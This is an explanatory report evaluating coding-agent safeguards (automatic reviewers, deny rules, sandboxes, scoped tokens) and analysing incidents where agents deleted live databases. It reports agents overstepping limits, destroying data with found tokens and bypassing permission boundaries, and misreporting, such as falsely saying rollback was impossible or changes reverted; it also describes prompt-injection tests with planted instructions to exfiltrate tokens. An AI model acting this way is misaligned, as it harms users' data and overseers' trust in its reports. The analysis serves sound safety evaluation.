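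None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But the models also resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the reviewer had little to block. The test is therefore very weak evidence about auto mode, though it is good evidence that these models are hard to mislead with these particular attacks. It also can't show that the true success rate is zero.

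Codex did worse, but its safeguards made a more visible difference. About 137 of 720 attacks succeeded with full access and 42 with Auto-review. Some of the reduction may come from the sandbox, which full access also removes.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. He described one kind of attack that he wasn't sure any version of auto mode could stop, and he would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Three weeks later, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic considered the behaviour to be working as designed.

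### Is auto mode as safe as an average user?

Anthropic tested whether auto mode is at least as safe as a typical user who answers the prompts by hand. For clearly dangerous commands, it probably is, since it did much better than the human testers. The figures from real sessions also support this conclusion, though they would not be convincing alone.

Anthropic also says auto mode matched or beat manual review "on every measure we tested", but it published a comparison with manual review for only two. Apollo compared the reviewer with an earlier version of itself, and Trajectory Labs compared the reviewer with unguarded models and a competitor's product.

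Nobody has compared automatic reviewers with people on vague requests. Ji and colleagues and Yang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same actions, so their high miss rates don't refute Anthropic's claim. A tired user might approve a command that cancels a job by number as readily as the reviewer did. But users know which jobs are theirs, so they know the missing rule even if they didn't write it down.

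Every miss rate Anthropic has published for auto mode contradicts its October statement that risky actions "are blocked." Users who would otherwise approve prompts without reading them are likely to be safer with auto mode. They would be safer still if they told the agent what it may touch, because the agent and the reviewer made far fewer mistakes when the request specified this.

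## Do limits set outside the model hold better?

Limits that don't rely on a model's judgement are more reliable than written instructions, but only for the actions they cover. They also have drawbacks. In a test of twelve agents, all completed fewer tasks under a strict security policy, and running them cost more.

### Deny rules

A deny rule is the simplest fixed limit. In Claude Code, it applies even in a session that bypasses permissions, and according to Anthropic, a user's hook can't override it.

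The rule is hard to write well. Blocking the delete command would protect tests/legacy, but it would also stop the agent from removing temporary files it had just made. Forbidding edits to that one folder is less disruptive and covers Claude Code's file tools and some shell commands, but Anthropic warns that a script the agent runs can still write there. The path rule also has no effect if the user writes it for the "Write" tool instead of the "Edit" tool.

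Most of what people want to forbid can't be written as a rule of this kind. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and looked for security rules that one of Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but nothing built in can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because that would require detecting a secret in a commit.

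The files came from GitHub's search results, not a random sample, and Yan's method found only about two-thirds of the security rules in them. Yan also left out hooks because they require code or a model's judgement, so a programmer could enforce more of these rules than the figures suggest. But rules the software will enforce look the same in the file as rules it won't, and users aren't told which are which.

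### Sandboxes

A sandbox can stop a script that a deny rule misses, but Claude Code's is off by default. When it is on, shell commands can still write to the project folder, including tests/legacy, as well as a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. The user can block sandboxed commands from writing to tests/legacy and add a deny rule for the file tools, which run outside the sandbox.

That would protect the folder well, but it would interfere with other work. Anthropic notes that common git commands fail when they need to replace a file the sandbox protects. Switching to an older version of the project could therefore fail if git had to replace a file in tests/legacy.

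Turning on the sandbox can also remove a protection. By default, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking, even in Manual mode. A user in Manual mode who turned on the sandbox and changed nothing else would no longer be asked before Claude Code deleted tests/legacy. This trade-off is deliberate, and users can choose to keep the prompts. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Inventive HQ.

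Anthropic recommends restricting both file and network access. Anthropic explains in its launch post for the sandbox that an agent with open network access could leak the user's keys, while an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network. Users who also want to restrict the file tools and MCP servers can run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic warns that even then, the agent can change any project folder the user makes writable.

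Docker does not work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database clients can't connect from inside it. Anthropic suggests running those commands outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. This exception is awkward because Claude Code can't restore a database from its file snapshots.

### Accounts and remote services

For databases and cloud services, the limit is better set by giving the agent a separate account with fewer permissions. Replit's read-only copy of live data works similarly. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent works in a separate virtual machine with a restricted credential, and Anthropic allows it to push code only to the branch it is working on.

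Someone has to set up the extra account, and a person or a more privileged process has to make any changes the agent can't. A read-only account also doesn't stop an agent from reading private data and sending it elsewhere.

### Agents with and without a gate

Dhuri, the independent researcher whose filter blocked 11 forbidden requests, ran the most direct test of a fixed limit against a written one. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis before running the agents on 24 and 25 October 2026, published the results in November, and declared no competing interests.

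The study used a 278-word rules file and four agents: OpenCode (version 1.19.3, running a DeepSeek model), Codex CLI (0.163.0), Claude Code (2.1.307) and Gemini CLI (0.65.0). All but Gemini CLI also faced four boundaries:

- a service that refused a request, next to an older route marked "do not use"
- a destructive administrator's command, with a powerful access token lying in a nearby file
- a planted instruction to send a token to another address
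- a planted recommendation to install an invented software package

The agents worked with no rules file, the rules file plus one rule about the boundary, or a neutral file of similar length. For the first three boundaries, Dhuri built a gate that compared each request with a fixed list and blocked the forbidden ones. Dhuri switched off the vendors' approval prompts and Codex's sandbox, so the results don't show how often the agents would cross these boundaries with the products' usual protections on.

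| Runs | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 with no rules file | Yes | Agents tried to cross in 3, all blocked |
| 45 with the rules file | Yes | Agents tried to cross in 2, all blocked |
| 60 with the neutral file | No | Agents crossed in 4 |
| 30 package tasks, with no file or the rules file | No | No crossings |

OpenCode made all the attempts behind the gate. In one run it sent seven forbidden requests, and the gate blocked them all. Without a gate, Codex and OpenCode each made two of the four crossings, and none destroyed data.

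Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file versions both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script put the gate in front of all of them at the three boundaries where it was available. The gate made a crossing impossible in those runs, so they can't show whether the rules file would have prevented any. Dhuri had also set a minimum of 20 runs per group for a verdict, but had only 15 because the prepaid credit for Gemini CLI ran out. None of the four boundary hypotheses received a verdict.

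The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, because Dhuri knew the forbidden routes in advance and put them on the list, and a working filter should block listed routes every time. The more useful finding is that an agent sometimes made forbidden requests despite a written rule against them, so there were requests for the gate to block.

The rules file may have made OpenCode less likely to use access tokens it found. It used them in all five runs without the file. With the file, it tried to in only one run, and the gate blocked it. But on ordinary coding tasks, Codex applied one of the file's rules more broadly than Dhuri intended, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points, whereas a gate would have applied its rules the same way to all four.

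### Flaws in the enforcement

Enforced limits are software, so they can have bugs. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/claude-code in npm* lists 20 published flaws in Claude Code, 18 of them rated high, in a snapshot from about March 2026. Most concern a prompt, a restriction on commands or files, or the check on whether to trust a project. One high-rated flaw is a sandbox escape, and a low-rated one let the agent get around a deny rule. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* separately lists 34 records since 2025, with an average severity of 7.1 out of 10. None of the 34 appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

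Two further sandbox flaws became public in 2026. Anthropic fixed the first, published in April, in version 2.1.64. According to vuln.today, the second was published on 29 June, had a severity of 7.7 and affected versions 2.1.38 to 2.1.162. Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163, and GitLab quotes Anthropic as saying that users with automatic updates already had the fix. For an older flaw, published in August 2025, Anthropic forced users of the affected versions to update, according to GitLab (2025).

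These notices don't say when Anthropic learned of each flaw, so it is hard to tell how quickly the company acted. The flaw disclosed in June was probably in the product for several months. Claude Code's version numbers rose by 34 between 16 July and 26 August, and at that pace the affected versions would span about five months.

These figures don't show that Claude Code is less secure than its competitors. Anthropic publishes Claude Code's flaws, and a product with no sandbox can't have a sandbox escape. The June flaw required the user to open a malicious project, so it matters more for defending against attackers than for preventing an agent's mistakes. Anthropic could fix that flaw for everyone who updated by correcting the code, but it has no equivalent fix for an automatic reviewer that misjudges what the user wanted.

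### What enforcement does to task success

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much work agents could still do under enforced limits. The researchers work at Accomplish AI, which paid for the study. They ran twelve models in their usual harnesses, including Claude Code 2.1.206 and Codex 0.142.5, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Each agent tried each task three times under three policies.

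Under the open policy, the agent had administrator rights and no restrictions. Under the next, it ran as an ordinary user. The strict policy also made most of the file system read-only and limited network access to 205 sites that developers commonly use. Linux enforced the limits, and the researchers didn't tell the agents about them.

Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell and its cost rose. The drops in success rate ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost increases from 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest cost increase. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, and its cost rose by 21%.

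Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required actions the policy prohibited, such as installing a program in a protected folder. The table covers the other 82 tasks.

| Outcome, share of runs | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
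| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. Developers who already run agents from an ordinary account therefore already have most of this loss, and the file and network limits might add little to it.

The loss also depended heavily on the task. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict policy, agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, where the policy blocked something that solution relied on, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could run the same check on its own routine jobs to see which ones a policy would disrupt.

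Agents rarely gave up when they hit a limit. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs of one agent on two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from building substitutes for tools or data the agent couldn't get in the usual way. Using a rules file to tell agents about the limits might save some of that effort, but the study didn't test this or whether the policies prevented any harm.

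### How far products differ

Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven agents' July 2026 releases and found that the agents offered very different amounts of protection. The table shows seven of them.

| Agent | Main fixed limits | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Caps on steps, cost and time | No |
| Pi | Loads a project's extensions and settings only from trusted folders | No |
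| OpenCode | Permission rules, but most actions inside the project run by default | No |
| Hermes | Blocks twelve kinds of catastrophic command even with approvals off | No, but can run commands in separate environments |
| Claude Code | Permission rules | Optional |
| Gemini CLI | Approval modes, with file and network policies for each | Yes |
| Codex | Command and network rules, user-written hooks | Yes, on Linux, macOS and Windows |

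Codex also has its automatic reviewer, which makes four layers. Mini-SWE-Agent has almost no safeguards, but it is a research tool of about 100 lines, and Barbaste and colleagues consider its limits sufficient for running benchmarks. OpenHands, which is not in the table, combines fixed patterns for dangerous commands with risk ratings that the agent gives its own actions, which are only as dependable as the agent.

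A sandbox takes several thousand lines of code, but a product's size doesn't predict whether it has one. Hermes is among the largest of the eleven products, yet it leaves isolation to the environment it runs in. Pi's developers left a sandbox out, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi's users know they have to provide their own isolation, but someone who turns on Claude Code's sandbox could easily assume, wrongly, that it covers the file tools.

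Barbaste and colleagues compared the designs but did not test how well any of them worked. For Claude Code, they relied on a circulating copy of the source code, not an official release.

### When settings undo the protection

Even when a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default if a required component is missing or the computer runs Windows without its Linux layer. Anthropic offers a setting that makes Claude Code exit instead, and recommends it to organisations that require sandboxing.

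The agent can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The user decides in Manual mode, and the automatic reviewer decides in auto mode. If the session bypasses permissions, or an old allow rule matches the command, the retry runs without a prompt. The operating system enforces the sandbox, but whether a blocked command can then run outside it depends on a user who may be tired, a second model or an old permission. In auto mode, the reviewer also judges requests by sandboxed commands to reach new network addresses.

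Users can switch off these retries, though until version 2.1.285 a project's settings could switch them back on. Without retries, a user who had protected tests/legacy would have to run some git commands by hand or exempt them from the sandbox. An exemption is quicker, but an exempted command runs with the user's full access. Organisations can block exemptions set in a project's files, but developers can still add them in their personal settings.

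## What do public reports of deleted data show?

Public reports show that agents have deleted live databases and large folders of work, but they rarely show that an advertised safety mode failed, because most leave out which modes were on. In the two best-documented cases, at Replit in July 2025 and at a company called PocketOS in April 2026, the agent had been given written safety instructions, and nothing outside the model stopped the deletion. Both users at first had reason to think their data was gone, but both got it back.

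### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, tried Replit's agent in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database. According to the agent, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The Stack reports that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and doubts that such a quickly built test project counts as "production".

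Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to make no more changes without his explicit permission. The freeze was probably just an instruction in the chat, though Fortune calls it a protective measure, which makes it sound like a Replit feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to complaints about ignored freezes by promising a planning-only mode, and Replit would have had little need for one if its harness already enforced a freeze.

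If so, the limit was advisory and no safety mode failed. The deletion is best classified as a gap in coverage, since the agent could write to the live database and none of these accounts mentions a Replit feature meant to prevent that. This classification is tentative because Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check how he worded the freeze or whether the instruction was still in the model's context when it acted.

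The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback would undo database changes, and blames Lemkin for not reading it. That seems a little harsh, because the same passage says that a rollback affects the "development environment", and someone who had just lost what he took to be live data could reasonably have wondered whether it applied. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

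Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He also promised several changes, which readers can check against Replit's later documentation.

| Promise in July 2025 | What Replit documented by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automatic separation of development and live databases | Two databases per app, and an agent that cannot modify the live one |
| Staging environments | A temporary copy of the live system for testing changes before publishing |
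| A planning-only mode | Plan Mode |
| Better rollback | Data recovery for existing databases, and seven days in which support staff can restore a removed one |

Replit therefore appears to have delivered all four, but the evidence is the company's own description, not a test of whether the separation holds. Delivery took longer than the announcement implied. Masad said that separating the databases would prevent such deletions "categorically", but some copied apps continued to share a database with their published versions until June 2026, almost eleven months later.

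### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single request to Railway, which hosted it. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses, without realising that it could also delete live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups attached to the volume.

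Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. He says Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" in its documentation, stressed human approval for privileged operations in its advice to users, and marketed Plan Mode as read-only until the user approves. He had also written safety rules for the project. Railway's relevant protections were backups and a 48-hour period for undoing deletions. These protections varied widely in what they covered.

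| Protection | What its provider said | What is known about 24 April | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Destructive Guardrails | They "can stop" commands and tool calls that could destroy live systems | Crane gives neither his run mode nor his Cursor version | Unknown |
| Cursor's Plan Mode | Read-only until the user approves | Crane does not say that he had turned it on | Probably off |
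| Written rules from Cursor and PocketOS | The agent should not guess, or run destructive git commands unasked | The agent had them in its instructions | None, because they were advisory |
| Railway's 48-hour undo | Users can reverse a deletion | It did not apply to the agent's request | Failure, or a gap if Railway had documented the exception |
| Railway's volume backups | Users can restore their data | Deleting the volume removed access to them, as Railway's documentation warned | Gap in coverage |

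The first entry matters most for this subject, but Crane's post doesn't contain enough information to fill it in. If he had set Cursor to run everything without checks, its protection was off. If Cursor should have prompted him for approval and didn't, the protection failed. If it did prompt him and he clicked "approve", the prompt worked. Crane calls Cursor's safeguards a failure without saying which of these happened. The wording he quotes is also weaker than he suggests, since a feature that "can stop" an action might not stop every one.

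He cites the December 2025 plan-mode case as an earlier failure of the same kind, but it is unclear whether those deletions happened in plan mode.

Railway's promise is easier to check. Before the incident, Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* told customers they had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a project or volume. A code sample further down shows that the system deleted a volume immediately unless the request asked for a delay. The text doesn't warn customers that this applied to requests sent by other software. After the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* confirmed that such requests took effect immediately and could not be undone, while the same deletion made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

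This looks like a failure of the advertised protection, because an exception that a reader could find only by studying a code sample is barely documented. Railway may have stated the exception in its technical reference, in which case the documentation excluded this deletion from the protection. Either way, a customer who had read the announcement would have expected to be able to undo the agent's actions.

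Crane says every Railway token gave complete access. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token in this case had the widest access available. Railway concedes that its page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. Customers in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, also asked for more limited tokens, so Crane was probably not the only one to miss the options.

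A narrower token might not have saved the database, though. The limits Railway describes for these tokens control where they work, but Crane also wanted to control what they could do. A token for managing the live site's web addresses would presumably have needed access to the live environment, where the database was.

### Did PocketOS get its data back?

Accounts of the recovery differ, mostly because they were written on different days. In his original post, Crane wrote that PocketOS was running again from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps. He had spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

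On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". But a week later, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still reported that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and had significant gaps. The same article quotes a Railway spokesperson who said the company had restored the data.

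The version with gaps matches Crane's first post, so it was probably out of date by then. Crane confirmed the recovery, but the claim that it was complete comes from Railway. Railway says it keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Its spokesperson attributed much of the delay to a support engineer who thought a colleague was already handling the case.

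### How the companies responded

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane on X that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway then changed its system so that a volume deleted by a software request also stays recoverable for 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens.

A customer later encountered the first of these changes. In August, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that volumes stayed visible after both the command-line tool and the programming interface had reported deleting them. Railway explained that volumes containing data now wait 48 hours before permanent removal, and the customer accepted that the deletions had worked. This is better evidence than the company's announcement because the customer noticed the delay without looking for it.

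Railway also made a new promise about its own MCP server that will be harder to keep. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through the server, saying its fixed set of tools means "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue". That limits which actions an agent can request, but it can't ensure that the agent uses an allowed tool on the right target. The agent at PocketOS acted on the wrong target.

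When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Railway could confirm what request reached its servers and what access the token gave. Cursor would be better placed to say which mode was on and whether its software had shown a prompt. Without its account, the main question about its safeguards remains open.

### What an agent's confession is worth

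Both stories spread with a "confession" from the agent. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and the agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken, which Crane treats as the agent going "on the record". But when a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates text that fits the conversation so far, including any accusation the user has just made.

Lemkin's question supplied the accusation: he asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and the agent agreed that it had. When asked for a score, it also rated its own conduct 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. The same agent had wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. Since it was wrong about a fact he could check, its account of its own motives deserves even less trust.

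The PocketOS confession has a similar problem. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, and said the deletion broke it. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the quoted rule did not cover it. The deletion arguably broke the spirit of the rule, and there was also a rule against guessing. But Crane takes the confession as proof that Cursor's safeguard failed, when it mainly shows that a model will readily agree it was at fault. Futurism also warned that his account relied heavily on the agent's own diagnosis.

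A log of the agent's requests and the product's settings would be much stronger evidence. Railway published the request, but neither Crane nor Lemkin published the settings.

### Later cases

Chandler also describes a deletion that Alexey Grigorev, founder of the data-science community DataTalks.Club, made public in March 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website on the same infrastructure as his existing course platform. The agent deleted the platform's live database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the database within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support.

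Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and let it make decisions he should have reviewed. This suggests that either he approved the agent's actions or the mode was off, but Chandler's account doesn't make clear which. Afterward, Grigorev added more backups, daily tests of restoring them, and deletion protection in his cloud settings, but he didn't change anything about the agent.

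In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 deleted the contents of a developer's personal website. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault", from the agent's own message), reports that the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands on its own. The agent mistook that database for a disposable one and used a tool to reset all 22 tables. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

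The user was clearly no longer approving actions manually, but Antipov does not name the permission mode. If the session bypassed all checks, the protection was off. If it ran in auto mode, the protection failed because the reviewer let a destructive action through. Prisma, which makes the database tool the agent used, says that since version 6.15 the tool has refused to run its most destructive commands for agents it detects until a person consents. That check may not have covered this command, or the developer may have had an older version.

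In the August case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to safely delete the temporary files agents leave behind. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched the session to older models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8. While testing the deletion safeguards, that model deleted 700 GB, including a week's work.

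Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch may have contributed. This is a reasonable guess, but supporting it would require running the same test with the original model. According to the article's headline, Guillemot lost his home directory, but according to its text, he lost his data folder. The difference helps determine the kind of failure, because Claude Code has special protection against commands that delete the home directory. Losing the whole directory might mean that this protection failed, but a data folder inside the home directory would not be covered, just as tests/legacy is not.

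TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The agent was rebuilding a test environment for software that analyses stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the environment contained links to the live working files and that the agent treated these links as ordinary folders. The deletion also damaged the project's git repository and made its file history unrecoverable.

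SC Media UK based its account on TechRadar's, which relied on a Reddit post that the user has since deleted, so the two articles amount to one unconfirmed report. The report could belong under any of the four headings because the permission mode is unknown, and the number of files and the speed of the deletion do not help to classify it.

### Hundreds of reports on GitHub

A larger collection can show whether these cases resemble what other users report. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), Al Hasan and Biswas of Case Western Reserve University collected 16,586 issues (posts in which users report bugs or ask for features) from the public GitHub pages of 13 code models and tools, including Claude Code. They wanted only cases where an agent caused unintended harm during ordinary work.

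A vote by three language models on each issue cut the collection to 789. Al Hasan and two other annotators then read these and removed set-up errors, feature requests and bugs that had done no operational harm, which left the study's 547 "confirmed failures". "Confirmed" means that people read each report and judged it to be a genuine safety failure, not that anyone reproduced the failure or inspected the user's machine.

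To check that they were labelling the reports consistently, the two added annotators practised on 100 issues together, then independently labelled sets of 30 and 39. The researchers compared the results with Al Hasan's labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.93 for the first set and 1.00 for the second. This suggests that the categories were clear, but it doesn't show that the users' reports were accurate.

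The table shows the four most common labels that matter here. A single report could receive several.

| Label | Reports | Share of the 547 | What the label means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | 40.4% | The agent disregarded an explicit instruction |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | The agent permanently deleted data or code without authorisation |
| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 18.3% | The agent got around an access control or permission boundary |
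| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | The agent claimed, without evidence, to have done something |

One report from September 2025 shows how these problems can combine. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code and leave all existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. Al Hasan and Biswas call false statements like this "deception" but say that they are not making a claim about the model's intent.

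Constraint violations, at the top of the table, are failures of advisory limits. Their rank fits the earlier evidence that agents sometimes ignore written rules. The 100 authorisation bypasses are more relevant to vendors' claims because they include cases where an agent crossed a boundary that something other than the model was supposed to enforce. In one case, Claude Code edited files outside the folder the user had authorised.

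The study's definition of a bypass does not separate a broken limit from one that the user had switched off. It covers circumventing an access control, but Al Hasan and Biswas also apply it to agents that run commands without the user's verification, which some users may have turned off. Anyone counting failed safety modes would have to check the 100 reports for the users' settings, which many users probably left out.

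The study may also miss some failures of the harness. Al Hasan and Biswas dropped six agent frameworks because their issue pages mostly contained interface bugs, local errors and similar problems. This made sense for a study of how models behave, but an approval prompt that fails to appear is also a software bug, and a serious one for users who rely on the prompt.

### How serious were they?

Al Hasan and Biswas rated the severity of the 547 failures on a five-level scale, and 326 (about 60%) fell into the top two levels. They rated 176 high, meaning severe damage that takes extensive work to repair, and 150 critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, such as the deletion of more than 3,000 lines of working code. Users reported data loss in 170 cases.

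The critical ratings may be somewhat too high, because a report written soon after an incident can't include a later recovery. An annotator who had only Crane's first post could reasonably have rated the PocketOS deletion critical, and Lemkin's agent told him his data was beyond recovery. Users who get their files back don't always update their posts. But users may also discover further damage after reporting an incident, so some ratings could be too low.

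The study's conclusions about causes are less well supported than its descriptions of harm. It attributes 244 reports to a failure to prioritise the user's instructions, and 122 to agents taking shortcuts that made errors disappear without solving the problem. Some of the evidence it quotes for these causes is the agents' own explanations, which resemble the confessions in the Replit and PocketOS cases. One agent, for example, wrote that it "tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it".

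Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 reports more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the harness, the software around it. They consider this result preliminary because public reports rarely include a record of what the agent and its harness did internally.

### What incident databases record

Two public databases collect AI incidents of all kinds, and both include PocketOS. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news about incidents and classifies them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives a short summary and lists the industries involved, the people affected, the types of harm and the task the AI system was doing. An AI system writes the summary and the reason for classifying the event as an incident. The OECD warns readers on the page not to treat the information as its official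 view.

The entry repeats that PocketOS suffered "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery. It also lists real estate as one of the industries, apparently because PocketOS makes rental software, although its customers mainly rent out cars. These errors matter little for a rough picture of where AI is causing harm, but they matter more for counting permanent losses or comparing industries.

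The AI Incident Database groups news reports about the same event under one incident number, so readers don't count each article as a separate incident. It lists five reports for the Replit case and three for PocketOS. One of the Replit reports, AI Incident Database's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), reprints the Tom's Hardware article, which does not mention that Lemkin recovered his data. The database words its own summaries carefully, writing that an agent "reportedly" deleted the PocketOS database.

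These entries are useful for finding cases and their coverage, but they lack the information needed to judge a safety mode, such as the product version, the permission settings and whether a prompt appeared. The databases could add fields for these details, but the fields would often stay empty because the news stories used as sources don't report them.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives 3.3%, which is not the rate at which agents fail, because the larger number counts GitHub issues, most of which concern other things. As with the plan-mode reports, nobody knows how many sessions went well, or how many of them had the relevant mode on.

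Reporting is also voluntary, and users whose sessions go well rarely post, which makes failures look more common than they are. But a user may never notice a small unwanted change, and a company that loses data may deal with the problem privately. Al Hasan and Biswas think their collection probably under-represents incidents at large organisations for this reason. Since these biases work in opposite directions, nobody can tell from the reports alone whether failures are more or less common than they appear.

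Dramatic incidents get more attention, which makes the sample even less typical. Crane's post had 6.5 million views, according to Notebookcheck. A nine-second deletion with a written confession makes a better story than the deletion of one test folder that is soon restored. Journalists also return to cases they already know, and Crane's post lists earlier Cursor incidents to show a pattern. Readers who see the same few events in many articles can easily overestimate how many there were.

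Comparisons between groups of reports have the same weakness. Bug fixing and system set-up account for more than 65% of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, but people may simply ask coding agents to fix bugs more often than anything else. The counts therefore can't establish how steeply risk rises with an agent's freedom to change things. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude at one point that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with this freedom, which is plausible because an agent that can only read files can't delete them. However, they acknowledge when discussing limitations that their figures are not estimates of comparative risk.

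Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The number of failure labels that Al Hasan and Biswas assigned rose from 47 for June 2025 to 100 for July and 182 for August, then fell to 99 for October and rose again to 179 for December. Growing use of the products could explain much of the initial rise. So could publicity, since the Replit story broke in mid-July and may have encouraged other users to report their losses.

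Chandler cites another count, of 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, as a sign that AI "scheming" has increased. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified these cases between October 2025 and March 2026. Without knowing how much agent use grew over those months, a reader can't tell whether each agent had become more likely to misbehave or people were just using agents more.

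## How can users and independent testers check a safety claim?

A test, unlike incident reports, can give a failure rate, because the tester knows how many attempts there were and which settings were on. The result applies only to the product version, model and kind of task tested, all of which change often. Users can answer some questions by reading instead of testing.

### What users can learn by reading

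The most useful detail in the documentation is what enforces the limit. If the vendor says the harness or the operating system blocks an action, the limit should hold whatever the model does. If the vendor says only that the agent doesn't do something, the limit may be advisory. Some documentation leaves this detail out. For example, Cursor users learned from a staff member's forum reply that Plan mode left all the agent's tools enabled.

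Where a vendor publishes the harness's source code, a programmer can look for the check there. Yang and colleagues cite the files in the public releases of Codex and Qwen Code that contain the automatic reviewers, and they reconstructed a review procedure from open-source code to run it with other models. For Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues had to rely on an unofficial copy of the source. Source code shows which tool calls reach a reviewer and what information it receives, but not how well the reviewer's model will judge those calls or what happens on the vendor's servers.

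Settings need care because a saved rule can apply in one mode but not in another. Auto mode suspends an allow rule that covers every Python program, but Anthropic says the rule applies again when the user switches modes. Someone who switched from auto mode to Manual mode to supervise a risky job more closely would therefore have no check on Python programs.

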